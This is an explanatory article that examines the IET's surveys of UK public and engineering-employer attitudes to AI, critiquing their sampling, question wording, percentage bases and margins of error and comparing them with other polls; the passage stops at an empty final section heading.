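# IET Surveys of Public and Employer Attitudes to Artificial Intelligence

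## The IET, its surveys and how to read them

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) is a British professional society for engineers and technologists, and a registered charity. According to Designing Buildings' *About The Institution of Engineering and Technology*, it formed in 2006 when the Institution of Electrical Engineers, with roots in 1871, merged with the Institution of Incorporated Engineers, with roots in 1884. The Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in the UK, licenses the IET to register people as Chartered Engineers, Incorporated Engineers, Engineering Technicians and ICT Technicians. The IET's *2025 Autumn Budget Representation* (2025), a submission to the Treasury, reports over 158,000 members in 153 countries and describes the IET as a "trusted adviser" offering independent and impartial evidence.

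The IET uses polls to support that advisory work. In its Treasury submission, it asks for £5–10 million for a public campaign on cyber security and cites its own survey of the public in support. The IET's *Written evidence (ACT0015)*, sent to Parliament, uses its AI figures in a similar way. Polls also get engineers into the news. Fieldwork for the 2023 AI poll ended two weeks before the UK's AI Safety Summit on 1–2 November, when journalists were looking for stories about AI.

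The IET has a stake in the results because it wants more people to become engineers and more public money for training, and a survey that finds a skills shortage helps with both. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and outside firms did the interviewing wherever the IET names a pollster. But the IET helped YouGov, the polling company behind its employer surveys, write the questions, so their wording deserves as much attention as the answers.

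### The five surveys

Five IET surveys are relevant to AI, but only one is entirely about it. Opinion Matters, a market research company, ran that survey online, and the results appear in the IET's press release *Artificial Intelligence behind three times more daily tasks than we think*. The IET also runs a skills survey of UK engineering employers, which its *Examining the digital skills challenges engineering firms are facing* describes as annual. Two editions include questions on AI: the IET's (2023) digital skills survey and its *UK Engineering and Technology Skills* (2025).

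AI is a smaller part of the other two surveys. In one, the IET (2023) asked employers in ten countries about the skills they need to cope with climate change. The IET's *2023 Sustainability skills survey* (2023) summarises the UK results and links them to the country's ambition to lead the world in AI. The other, reported in the IET's *Cyber Crisis* (2025), was a public poll on hacking and data protection.

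| Survey | Fieldwork | Pollster | Who answered | Sample | Method | What the IET published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 digital skills survey | 27 Sept–30 Oct 2022 | YouGov | Managers at UK engineering employers | 1,235 | Online panel, weighted by firm size and region | Report with question wording and bases |
| 2023 international green skills survey | 17 Aug–10 Sept 2023 | YouGov | Managers at engineering employers in ten countries | 2,142 (UK 1,007) | Online; only the UK sample weighted to be representative | Report with questions, plus a data appendix |
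| 2023 AI poll | 16–18 Oct 2023 | Opinion Matters | UK consumers | 2,008 | Online panel | Press release |
| 2025 employer skills survey | 10 Feb–17 Mar 2025 | YouGov | Managers at UK engineering employers | 1,316 | Online panel, weighted by firm size and region | Report with question wording and bases |
| 2025 cyber poll | Not stated (released Oct 2025) | Not stated | UK adults | About 2,000 | Not stated | Headline results on a campaign page |

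The year in a survey's title is not always the year of its fieldwork. YouGov finished the "2023" digital skills survey a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so employers' answers reflect AI as they knew it before chatbots were widely discussed. The green skills report gives 17 August as the start of fieldwork, while the IET (2023) gives 21 August in its press release, but the difference is too small to matter much.

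In its two UK employer reports, the IET prints the wording of each question and the number of people who answered it under the chart. The green skills survey also has a separate appendix, *International green skills 2023 survey* (2023), which the IET says contains all the data behind the findings. Readers can check most claims in these reports, although there are some mistakes. In the digital skills report, for example, the table that should break down the sample by firm size and nation labels the numbers with industry names instead.

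The IET publishes far less detail about its public polls. The press release for the AI poll gives the pollster, dates and sample size, but not the question wording, answer options or tables. The cyber campaign page gives none of this, and the sample size of 2,000 comes from a news page where the IET describes its media coverage. Opinion Matters may have run that poll too, since the IET (2024) used the firm for an earlier poll on passwords, with 2,000 people aged 16 and over, but that is a guess.

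Surveys can be published in more detail. For example, the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued a technical annex with its *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) that sets out the method and reproduces the questionnaires.

### Who gets into the sample

In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from a list that covers everyone or nearly everyone, so each person has a known chance of selection. In an online panel, people sign up to answer surveys, often for small rewards, and the pollster picks from these volunteers to match the population on traits such as age and region. The pollster then corrects any remaining mismatch by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'.

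The 2025 employer survey shows how weighting works. From its UK panel of over 2.5 million people, YouGov drew 1,316 managers at businesses with at least six staff, including at least one in engineering or technology. Of these managers, 155 were in Scotland, which was more than Scotland's share of engineering employers. YouGov therefore weighted them down to 82, so each Scottish answer counts as about half a response in the UK total.

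Weighting also determines what "engineering employers" means in the IET's findings. After weighting, 711 of the 1,316 respondents (54%) work for organisations with 250 or more staff, though firms of that size are a small minority of British businesses by number. The percentage of "engineering employers" using AI is therefore better read as a share of the managers surveyed than as a share of companies. Large firms in this survey use AI more than small ones, so the percentage is probably higher than the share of companies using it.

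The green skills survey's results for countries outside the UK need more caution. Each of the nine other countries had between 100 respondents (Egypt) and 234 (India), and the IET warns that these samples do not represent engineering employers in each country.

### What a percentage is a percentage of

Pollsters call the group behind a percentage its base. In the 2023 AI poll, 51% of the 2,008 people surveyed, or about 1,024, felt nervous about a future with AI. The press release reports that 42% were nervous because they did not know who controls AI. The base for this figure is the nervous group alone, so it represents about 430 people, or 21% of the whole sample. Reporting it as "42% of Britons" would double the true figure.

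Sometimes the base isn't clear. The release reports that 39% worried about mass unemployment, straight after saying that 51% were nervous. If the base is everyone, then 39% of the public had that worry. If it is only those who were nervous, the figure for the whole sample is about 20%, plus anyone else who would have given the same answer. Without tables, it is impossible to tell which reading is right. The 2025 employer report does state the base. It shows that 24% of the 757 AI users use large language models (the technology behind chatbots), which is about 14% of all 1,316 respondents.

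The form of a question also affects the figures. Some questions ask people to tick whatever applies from a list, while others ask whether they agree with a statement. Lists tend to produce lower figures than statements because people tick only the few items that come to mind first, and cannot tick any that the pollster left off. Everyone also has to take a position on a statement, and some people will agree with almost anything.

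The 2025 employer survey used several question formats. When asked to agree or disagree, 84% of employers agreed that their organisation was confident about embracing new technology. When asked to tick the digital skills they struggled to recruit, only 15% ticked automation. But when the same people answered yes or no for each skill in turn, 30% said their organisation lacked the automation skills it needed. Struggling to recruit a skill is different from lacking it, so the question format can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it.

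This matters for the AI poll, where 36% thought the government should do more to regulate AI. If people ticked that answer from a list, the other 64% only left it unticked, which is not the same as rejecting regulation. Had the pollster asked them to agree or disagree with the same sentence, the share in favour could have been much higher. Without the question wording, it is hard to compare the 36% with figures from other polls.

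### The margin of error

Suppose a pollster draws people at random and half of them give a certain answer. Another random draw would give a slightly different result, and the margin of error says how far apart such results are likely to be. The usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of people who gave the answer and n is the number who answered the question. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin wide enough that 95 in 100 random samples would fall within it of the true share.

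For the AI poll, with p set at 0.5 and n at 2,008, p(1−p) is 0.25. Dividing by 2,008 gives 0.0001245, whose square root is 0.01116. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.0219, or about ±2.2 percentage points. The same steps give about ±3.1 points for the roughly 1,024 nervous people. Halving the sample increases the margin by about 40% rather than doubling it, because the margin depends on the square root of n.

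Allowing for sampling error alone, the 51% who felt nervous could represent about 49% to 53% of the public. The IET's summary fairly describes this as "one in two", but the poll can't establish the "over half" that the IET uses further down. The margin is much wider for very small groups. For the 32 employers from Northern Ireland in the 2025 skills survey, it is about ±17 points for a result of 50%, and the IET rightly advises caution with their results.

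For an online panel, all this is only a rough guide. The formula assumes random selection, but the panel's members volunteered. It also accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for the exclusion of people who could never have taken part. That exclusion matters in a poll about AI, because people who avoid the internet may well feel differently about AI from people who fill in surveys online. Weighting by age and region can't replace the people left out.

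The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, dealt with this in its privacy research by having the research company Savanta interview 500 people with very low or no digital familiarity by telephone (ICO, 2025). The IET's AI poll had no such supplement, as far as its published method shows. If the missing people do think differently, asking 20,000 panel members instead of 2,000 would give a more precise answer with the same skew.

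The error is likely to be at least ±2.2 points, so gaps of two or three points between answers deserve little weight. A gap of fifteen points on the same question probably reflects a real difference.

### The Veracity Index

The IET also works with the polling company Ipsos to include engineers in the Veracity Index, a survey that has measured since 1983 which professions the British public trusts to tell the truth. 2025 was the seventh year they had done so, according to the IET's *Engineers rank among Britain’s most trusted* (2025). Ipsos (2025) interviewed 1,022 British adults by telephone between 5 and 11 November 2025. Interviewers read out 28 types of people and asked respondents whether they "generally trust them to tell the truth, or not".

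In Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025), 90% of respondents said they trusted engineers to tell the truth, 5% said they did not and 5% didn't know. Only nurses scored higher, at 92%. Doctors came third with 85%, and social media influencers came last with 6%. Engineers scored 89% in 2020, 85% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, according to The Engineer's *Poll finds engineers are Britain’s second most trusted profession* (2024).

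The 90% figure is more reliable than those from the IET's own public polls. Ipsos publishes the exact question and full tables by age, region, income and party. It filled quotas to match the population, so the sample isn't a strict probability sample, but a telephone call can reach people who would never join an online panel. And 90% is so far above 50% that no plausible error would eliminate the majority.

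However, it measures whether people think engineers are honest, not whether they trust AI or think engineers are good at their jobs. It is also unclear whether people asked about "engineers" picture someone who trains AI models or someone who designs bridges or repairs boilers. The public faces of AI companies are often their chief executives, and business leaders scored 31% in the same survey.

*Trust in professions engineers hold their ground in 2025* (IET, 2025), a post on the IET's community site, conflates trust in engineers with trust in AI. It argues that public confidence gets engineers a hearing in policy debates, including when they are "shaping the future of AI". That may be true, but confidence in engineers does not measure trust in the technology. Ipsos (2026) has since added AI chatbots and tech entrepreneurs as separate items to a different survey, the Global Trustworthiness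 Index.

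## What the public said about AI, deepfakes and online safety

The Veracity Index covers trust in engineers, while the IET's 2023 AI poll covers opinions of the technology itself. Of the poll's 2,008 respondents, 51% felt nervous about a future with AI. The IET also reports that 39% feared mass unemployment, 36% were concerned about privacy and 31% felt anxious about what AI could do in the future.

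Oddly, 51% of respondents were nervous about a future with AI, but only 31% were anxious about what it could do in that future. Respondents may have picked from a list of feelings, with the 51% covering everyone who chose a negative one. "Nervous" would then cover a range of feelings, including mild worry. This is a guess, because the IET hasn't published the questions.

Respondents also saw uses for AI: 46% in manufacturing, 39% in healthcare, 32% in medical diagnosis and 24% in tackling climate change. The IET says people "recognise and welcome" AI's role in these fields, but the answers may show only recognition, since someone who expects AI to replace factory workers could pick manufacturing and dread the result. Another 29% wanted more information about how AI works and how to use it.

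Some of the IET's figures are inconsistent. Its press release puts healthcare at 38% in the opening summary and 39% further down. It also gives 69% for search engines as a place where people come across AI, but *Exploring our 'hidden touch points' with AI*, an IET campaign page about the same poll, gives 66%. Both pages give 66% for social media, so the campaign page's figure for search engines may be a copying error. These differences are too small to change any conclusion.

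### Why people felt nervous

The IET reports five reasons for nervousness, each as a percentage of the 51% of respondents who were nervous. Multiplying each figure by 0.51 gives the share of all respondents. In the nervous group, 40% cited AI fakes, which is about 20% of all respondents (0.40 × 0.51 = 0.204), or 410 people.

| Reason | Share of the nervous | Share of everyone asked | People (approx.) |
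|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing who controls AI | 42% | 21% | 430 |
| Not being able to tell what is real from AI fakes | 40% | 20% | 410 |
| AI becoming autonomous and out of control | 38% | 19% | 390 |
| AI surpassing human intelligence | 31% | 16% | 320 |
| Government regulation failing to keep pace with AI | 30% | 15% | 310 |

The percentages for the nervous group add up to 181%, so people could give more than one reason. The top three reasons are too close to rank.

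The converted figures are minimums because the IET reports no answers from people who weren't nervous about AI in general, and they may still have worried about fakes. At least a fifth of the poll's respondents had this worry in October 2023.

### Deepfakes

Surveys that ask directly about deepfakes find far more concern. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% of 1,403 UK adults surveyed were concerned about them. This is compatible with the IET's 20% because the two surveys asked different questions. In the IET's poll, fakes were one of several possible reasons for a general feeling that only half the sample had. In the deepfake survey, people only had to say whether the subject concerned them, and few people will say that realistic fake videos don't concern them at all. The 90% could therefore include people who rarely think about deepfakes, and people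 outside the IET's 20% could still be worried about them.

On average, 15% of people in the same survey reported exposure to harmful deepfakes, such as pornography, scams and health misinformation. The true share is probably higher, because people can only report the fakes they noticed.

The consumer group Which? tested whether people notice deepfakes. According to The Independent's *Most people cannot spot AI deepfakes in scam test, survey finds* (2026), seven in ten of the 514 adults who took part failed to tell real videos from fake ones. Of all the participants, 21% identified only one clip correctly and 8% got every clip wrong. One fake showed staff of the pharmacy chain Boots promoting an unlicensed weight loss product.

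With a sample of 514, the margin of error on the seven in ten figure is about ±4 points, too small to change the conclusion. The test may overstate people's ability to spot fakes, since they knew that some of the clips were fake and were looking for signs. On the other hand, someone who sees a suspicious advert at home can check who posted it. Either way, the worried people who told the IET they couldn't tell what was real were probably right, and many of those who weren't worried may have been overconfident.

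In DSIT's Public Engagement Survey, which ran from November 2025 to March 2026, 74% of respondents were concerned that information produced by AI might be inaccurate. That includes ordinary mistakes by chatbots, which the IET's question about fakes did not cover.

### Do people use AI three times more than they think?

The press release for the AI poll has the headline "Artificial Intelligence behind three times more daily tasks than we think". To support this, the IET would need to compare how often people think they use AI with how often they actually do. It has a rough measure of perceived use, since it reports that, on average, the public recognises that AI plays a role in something they do at least once a day. The release contains no measurement of actual use and no explanation of where the "three times" comes from.

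The IET also rewords "on average" and "at least once a day" as "most people believe they only use AI once a day". An average doesn't show what most people believe, and "at least once" can mean more than once.

The release lists "hidden touch points" for AI: search engines (69%), social media (66%), streaming services (51%), tools such as Google Translate (31%), and autocorrect and grammar checkers (29%). It is unclear whether these percentages refer to people who use each tool or people who know that it contains AI. The word "hidden" fits the second reading less well, because it would mean that 69% of people know search engines use AI.

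If the percentages show how many people use each tool, the figure of three might have come from adding them up. They total 246%, so the average person uses about 2.5 of the five tools. A few more tools on the questionnaire could have brought this to three, for comparison with the "once a day" that people recognised. But this method would count tools rather than how often people use them. Someone who searches the web twenty times a day would score only one for those searches, so the true multiple could be far higher than three.

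The broader point that people use AI without noticing is plausible. Gopichand Katragadda, then the IET's president, noted in the release that map navigation and entertainment recommendations already depend on AI. People may have become more aware of this since. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a June 2026 Deltapoll survey of 2,055 UK adults, in which 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

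Any such figure also depends on what people understand by AI. Before asking about AI in June 2026, the ONS, the UK's statistics office, defined it for respondents as technology that learns to perform tasks by processing large amounts of data. People given that definition might count a streaming service's recommendations as AI, while someone who thinks AI means ChatGPT would not. The IET hasn't said whether its respondents saw a definition.

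### Why 36% wanted more regulation and 72% wanted laws

In the 2023 AI poll, 36% thought the government should do more to regulate AI. In a November 2024 survey from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The research organisation NatCen carried out this survey with its own probability-based panel, according to its *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*

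Most of the difference between the surveys probably comes from what each one asked. Public opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in thirteen months. In King's College London's figures, the share of UK adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose by only four points in almost three years. Sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, and although the probability-based panel is the better sample, a better sample alone would rarely double a result.

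To choose "The government should do more", people need some idea of what the government already does, and they have to find it lacking. Someone who knows nothing about AI policy might well skip it. The question about comfort only requires a person to feel that laws would be reassuring. It would also attract people who think existing laws are good enough and want to keep them.

The IET's wording also makes the government responsible for the solution, which may put off people who want strict rules but don't trust ministers to write them. Many people seem to hold both views. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* describes newer polling from the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest, and 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The word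 "independent" probably raised support by removing the objection to politicians, and people have little reason to say no when a question doesn't mention cost.

The examples people had in mind may also have affected their answers. The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey asked about particular uses of AI in areas such as policing, healthcare and finance, while the IET's poll covered playlists, search engines and autocorrect. Someone who has just considered whether the police should use AI has a more obvious reason to want laws than someone thinking about a spelling checker. If the IET's respondents chose the answer from a list, that would have lowered the figure further.

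The 36% is closer to the share of people who had a complaint about the government's efforts, and the 72% to the share who would welcome legal protection, so neither is a definitive measure of support for regulation. The 72% is better evidence of whether the public would accept AI laws because it comes from a better sample and a more relevant question. It doesn't show how many people would put such laws ahead of other priorities.

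Political views could also affect the answers. *Artificial intelligence* (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of NatCen's British Social Attitudes report, examines how political orientation relates to opinions on AI regulation. The IET's release has no breakdown by politics, age or region, so readers can't tell whether its 36% figure varies with political views.

### How opinion has changed since 2023

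The IET's finding that about half the public was uneasy about AI fits other evidence from the time. In October 2023, the month of the IET's poll, 48% of UK adults thought AI had more risks than benefits, according to King's College London. By June 2026, this had risen to 52%. Ipsos' *The British reserve* shows a larger shift on a similar question. The share of Britons who thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026.

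YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, from September 2026, also suggests that worry is growing. YouGov published it after a week of prominent warnings about AI, and the IET ran its poll during the build-up to the AI Safety Summit. News like this can raise worry temporarily, so it is risky to infer a trend from those two polls alone. The King's and Ipsos comparisons are stronger evidence because each repeats a measure over several years.

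King's College London's *AI and the future of work* reports that 41% of 2,000 people surveyed in April 2026 were afraid of AI, ten points below the 51% who told the IET they were nervous. This newer, lower figure may not mean that people have become calmer, because "afraid" is a stronger word than "nervous" and the King's survey let people decline to take a side, as a quarter to a third did on each statement. Only 24% thought AI was positive for humanity.

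Negative opinions don't stop people from using AI. In the April survey, 48% said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies, yet 43% expected to use AI in the future and 26% did not. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October 2026, found that half of Britons use it every week despite concerns about privacy and trust. This suggests that the mixture of nervousness and everyday use the IET described in 2023 has persisted.

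Worry about jobs now looks more widespread than the IET's 39% figure for mass unemployment. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impact and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it creates. Part of the difference comes from wording, since a country can lose more jobs than it gains without reaching mass unemployment. But half also expected the impact to be worse than a normal recession, and one in five thought AI would cause civil unrest. These are severe predictions, so concern has probably grown too.

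Ipsos found that 37% of Britons trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, compared with an average of 47% across 32 countries. The IET's figure of 36% for privacy concerns looks low given this lack of trust, although not trusting a company isn't quite the same as being concerned about it.

### Hacking and data protection

The IET returned to personal data in its 2025 cyber poll of about 2,000 UK adults. Only 24% felt that their data was secure, and over a quarter suspected companies of selling it without consent. The IET also reports that:

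- 14% had been victims of cybercrime
- 56% worried about future hacks
- 74% believed hackers were getting more inventive, and 67% said they were harder to detect
- one in three said they had seen more hacking that year than ever before
- over a third didn't know what to do after a hack
- one in five thought people exaggerated the risks

Victims were more common among people aged 25 to 34, a fifth of whom were affected, according to the IET's submission to the Treasury. Fraudulent messages had reached 18% of people on Facebook, 17% on WhatsApp, 14% by text and 12% on Instagram. The IET lists these figures under "Daily digital attacks" but doesn't say whether people received the messages every day.

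The IET's summary of the campaign refers to "rising fears", but a single poll can't show a rise. The closest earlier comparison, the IET's password poll of May 2024, suggests that fears weren't rising. In that poll, 73% thought hackers were becoming harder to detect, compared with 67% in 2025. Each poll had about 2,000 respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, though a change in the wording could. In both polls, over a third said they wouldn't know what to do after a hack.

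The results on what people do after a hack should be read with caution. Only half monitor their accounts more closely, one in eight change nothing, and just 27% of 16–24-year-olds become more vigilant. If only victims answered, these results come from 14% of 2,000 people, or about 280, of whom about 35 changed nothing. The figure for young people is even less reliable. If they make up an eighth of the sample and are hacked at the average rate, it is based on about 35 victims and has a margin of error of roughly ±15 points. The IET may instead have asked everyone what they would do, which would make the samples larger but the answers hypothetical.

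Seventy per cent of respondents said businesses must do more to protect personal data. The campaign page says that 66% wanted "government action and public awareness campaigns", while the IET's summary says that two-thirds called for more government investment. The exact question matters because a person could easily want the government to act against hackers without wanting it to spend more.

None of the published findings from the cyber poll is about AI or deepfakes. The scams it covers include romance fraud and fake investments, which criminals can run with or without AI.

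The poll also has less to do with critical infrastructure than the campaign page might suggest. The reported answers are all about people's own accounts, messages and data, or about who should protect them. The page's statement that cyber security remains "a key threat to our critical national infrastructure" is the opinion of Junade Ali, a cyber security expert and IET Fellow. Its examples of QR codes in GP practices and museums also come from an expert, Anni Feng, who chairs the IET's Digital Futures Policy Centre. The IET does not appear to have asked the public about AI in critical infrastructure, or to have polled them on AI at all since October 2023, although it is unclear whether any of its four press releases from October and December 2026 reports a new poll.

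## What engineering employers said about AI

The IET has asked employers about AI more recently than it has asked the public. Its 2025 skills survey of 1,316 managers has a short section on whether employers use AI, which types they use and how they expect to benefit. The survey included no question on safety, trust or ethics, so it can't show whether employers share the public's nervousness.

### How many employers use AI

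YouGov asked whether organisations use AI software or equipment to optimise their products or services. According to the IET, 58% do, 23% don't yet but plan to, and 13% have no plans to. The other 6% presumably didn't know.

The IET may have swapped the figures for employers who plan to use AI (23%) and those who have no plans to (13%). YouGov asked a later question only of employers who use AI or plan to, and the report gives that group as 936. Of these, 757 use AI, which leaves 179 who plan to, or about 14% of the full sample. If 23% planned to use AI, there should be about 300. Weighting could explain a difference of a point or two, but probably not nine. If the figures were swapped, 71% of employers use AI or plan to, not 81%, and nearly a quarter have no plans to use it.

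The report is also unclear about how many employers use AI regularly. It says that 18% "of these" do, which would mean 18% of employers that use AI, or only 10% of all employers. But it also gives regular use by nation (18% in England, 10% in Scotland) next to figures for all employers in each nation, which suggests that the 18% is a share of all employers. In that case, about three in ten of those that use AI do so regularly. Most don't on either reading, so the IET's conclusion that employers have "already embedded" AI is too strong.

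AI use is higher among organisations with 250 or more staff (66%) than among smaller ones (49%). Since most British firms are small, the share of companies using AI is probably nearer 49% than 58%. Employers in London (86%) and in IT and communications (82%) are the most likely to use it. Aerospace and defence has the lowest figure, at 45%, but only 31 respondents came from that industry, so the margin of error is about ±18 points.

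The most common use is data analysis, which includes financial modelling and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a machine will need repair). Generative design, in which software proposes designs that meet set requirements, comes second.

| Type of AI | Share of AI users | Share of all employers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 56% | 32% |
| Generative design | 36% | 21% |
| Computer vision (software that interprets images) | 26% | 15% |
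| Route planning | 24% | 14% |
| Large language models | 24% | 14% |
| Generative art | 17% | 10% |

The figure for large language models looks low for early 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Managers who had just answered a question about optimising products may not have counted staff who use a chatbot to write emails, and some may not have known that their staff did so. The fieldwork is almost two years old, and use has probably grown since.

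### Skills and expected benefits

The 2025 survey doesn't show how many employers lack AI skills, because AI isn't one of the ten digital skills that YouGov listed. It appears only as an example of "specialist digital skills", alongside data analytics, automation and cyber security. In the IET report, 39% of employers thought this broad group of skills would be important for growth. In answer to another question, 23% said they struggled to recruit people with specialist digital skills, but the example in that question was updating systems and tracking progress, not AI.

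Automation is the skill on the list closest to AI. Thirty percent of employers lacked it, 42% had it, and the rest didn't know or thought the question didn't apply. The two fields overlap, but a factory can automate a production line with robots that follow fixed instructions and use no AI. AI projects also need data engineering skills, which 24% of employers lacked, and software engineering skills, which 23% lacked.

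EngineeringUK's *The IET publishes results of engineering and technology skills survey* (2025) points out that some of the answers seem contradictory. While 61% of employers felt the current workforce was fit for purpose, 76% struggled to recruit for certain skills. Both can be true if employers are happy with their current staff but find it hard to hire more. Difficulty recruiting therefore doesn't show that the people now working on AI lack the skills to do that work properly.

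YouGov asked employers that use AI, or plan to, what benefits they expected from it over the next five years. Of these, 61% expected improved productivity, 50% better problem solving and 40% higher profits. Those expecting improved productivity made up about 43% of the whole sample. Only 3% expected no benefit, but YouGov didn't ask employers with no plans to use AI, who would be most likely to give that answer.

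YouGov asked only how AI would benefit the business. Managers could tick "emergence of new job roles" but not the loss of existing ones. 25% ticked "new skills needed within the workforce", which could also be a drawback. A manager who expected AI to raise output but also cause serious design errors could record only the first opinion. The results show optimism about AI's benefits to business, but they don't show that employers consider it safe.

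Employers that use AI also rated themselves better at sharing technical knowledge. For instance, 63% said they shared it effectively with universities, compared with 26% of non-users. AI may not be the reason. The mix of industries could explain part of the gap, since IT and communications firms are the heaviest users of AI and 62% of them said they shared knowledge well with universities. Some managers may also rate everything their organisation does more favourably.

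### AI skills before ChatGPT

In its earlier digital skills survey, the IET asked employers directly about AI skills, though the answers, from 2022, are now mainly of historical interest. Of the 1,235 employers, 31% expected AI and machine learning to be an important area of growth for their sector in the next five years. Of that 31%, half said they lacked the necessary skills, 41% said they had them and 9% didn't know.

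Half of the 31% of employers who thought AI important lacked the skills for it, which is about 16% of all employers, or roughly 190. YouGov didn't ask the other 69% whether they had AI skills. Many of them probably didn't, but they also didn't expect AI to matter much in their sector. The 16% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many employers felt an unmet need for AI skills, but not of how many lacked those skills.

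AI was also the least chosen of the four areas on the list, behind energy and environmental sustainability (54%), data analytics (39%) and cloud computing (36%). Among employers that lacked AI skills, 48% needed engineers with a degree or higher qualification and 32% needed technicians. The IET later quoted the 32% figure to Parliament, but it represents only about 5% of all employers.

YouGov also asked which technologies engineers should understand, both at the time and in five years' time. The share choosing AI rose from 24% for the present to 36% for five years ahead, and the share choosing machine learning rose from 33% to 39%. Machine learning is a type of AI, so anyone who chose machine learning should also have chosen AI. The lower figures for AI suggest that some managers took the term to mean something more advanced than the software they already had.

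The two surveys can't show how quickly AI use grew, because the 2022 question was about what staff worked with and the 2025 question was about what the organisation used AI for. In 2022, 45% of employers had at least some staff who regularly used AI. In 2025, 58% used it to optimise their products or services, which would be a rise of 13 points if the figures were comparable. Comparing the 45% with the 18% who used AI "regularly" in 2025 would instead give a fall of 27 points, which is hard to believe.

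### AI in the green skills survey

The 2023 international green skills survey covered ten countries: the UK, Germany, India, China, Malaysia, Australia, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and the USA. The IET's listed samples for these countries add up to the survey's total of 2,142 respondents. However, EnterpriseAM's *Fewer than 4% of global engineering firms have confidence in their climate* (2024) says the survey covered eight countries.

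The mistake probably comes from a main IET finding that fewer than 5% of companies "across 8 countries" had all the skills they needed to be resilient to climate change. The other two countries, the UK and Australia, had 10% and 7%. *UK not ready or resilient against impact of climate change* (West, 2023) also mentions eight countries, but those are the ones where employers favoured retraining their staff, and the article names all ten countries surveyed.

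YouGov asked employers which technological changes they had made in the previous three years to lower their environmental impact. Introducing AI was among the top three answers in Germany, India, China, Australia and the USA. In the UK, only 17% had introduced AI for this purpose, which the IET (2023) reports was lower than in the other countries. The IET concludes that slow adoption of digital technology is holding back the UK's ambition to lead the world in AI and sustainability.

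The 17% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. A company that uses AI to detect faults or plan deliveries would count towards it only if it had introduced the AI to cut its environmental impact. A year earlier, 45% of UK engineering employers had reported that some of their staff regularly used AI. Many of them therefore probably had AI that they hadn't introduced for environmental reasons.

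The comparison between countries is also unreliable. The samples outside the UK were small and unrepresentative, and they could include firms with fewer than six staff, which YouGov excluded in the UK. British employers may well have lagged behind, since they were also less likely to have made any technological change for the environment (71%, against at least 88% elsewhere). But that gap suggests they were doing less about their environmental impact in general, and it is weak evidence about AI in particular.

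### Why employers can't speak for engineers

YouGov sent these surveys to senior decision-makers, who didn't have to be engineers. Most of the questions were about what the organisation uses, what it lacks and whom it struggles to hire. A personnel director can answer these well without an opinion on whether AI should control a railway signal.

YouGov didn't ask these managers about the risks of AI, and their answers might not have been well informed if it had. In the 2022 survey, 36% of respondents said senior leaders in their organisation understood AI, while 46% said those leaders didn't. An engineer who thinks the company is using AI unsafely may also not have told the manager who answered the survey. The employer surveys are therefore much better evidence of demand for skills than of professional opinion on safety.

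The IET doesn't appear to have polled engineers or its own members about AI in 2025 or 2026. Its media work on AI has relied on individual experts. In January 2026, according to the IET, Junade Ali argued that regulators and engineers should work together from the earliest stages of AI development to make systems safe by design. Graham Herries commented on the future of "laptop class" jobs. These are informed opinions, but they don't show how many IET members agree.

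Professional bodies outside engineering have also surveyed practitioners about AI. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* draws on more than 3,100 responses from chartered surveyors and others.

### Surveys that did ask engineers

Engineers Australia, the country's professional body for engineers, asked what AI's most significant impact on the profession is today. Australian Manufacturing's *Engineers cite productivity as AI’s biggest impact on profession, survey finds* reports that 67% chose productivity and efficiency, 22% job disruption, 7% security issues and 4% innovation. The article doesn't give the sample size, dates or method, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or judge how well the respondents represent Australian engineers.

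The four figures add up to 100%, which suggests that each person could choose only one answer. An engineer who worried a lot about security but had so far mostly seen AI save time would have chosen productivity, so the 7% is not the share of engineers who worry about security. The 67% also does not show that engineers think their jobs are safe, although Engineers Australia's president, Tom Goerke, took the results to mean that they largely see AI as a tool that supports their work.

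A British poll shows how much question format affects the results. For *The Promise and Peril of AI*, the Institution of Mechanical Engineers and its magazine asked readers about their hopes and fears less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents could name several concerns. The most common was reduced human oversight (66%), followed by cybersecurity (50.5%) and bias in decision-making (47.4%).

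The IMechE poll also covered professional judgements that the IET's employer surveys did not. Most respondents (54.1%) weren't comfortable with AI making critical decisions in engineering projects, and 69.7% wanted heavy regulation of AI in engineering. But only 125 engineers replied, and they were readers who chose to take part. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ±9 points, so the 54.1% doesn't establish that a majority of engineers felt this way. The 69.7% exceeds half by more than that margin, but self-selection could still account for the majority.

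More recent evidence on trust is also weak. In *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), the commercial website Omni Calculator reports that only 6% of respondents trust AI without hesitation. The sample of 402 included students as well as working engineers, and "without hesitation" is a very demanding standard. Engineers routinely check the output of software they consider reliable, so someone who hesitates before trusting AI doesn't necessarily think it is dangerous.

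In the IMechE poll, 61.3% of respondents felt positive about the introduction of AI in engineering, and 69.7% wanted heavy regulation. At least three in ten therefore held both views.

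## How the press and the IET used the findings

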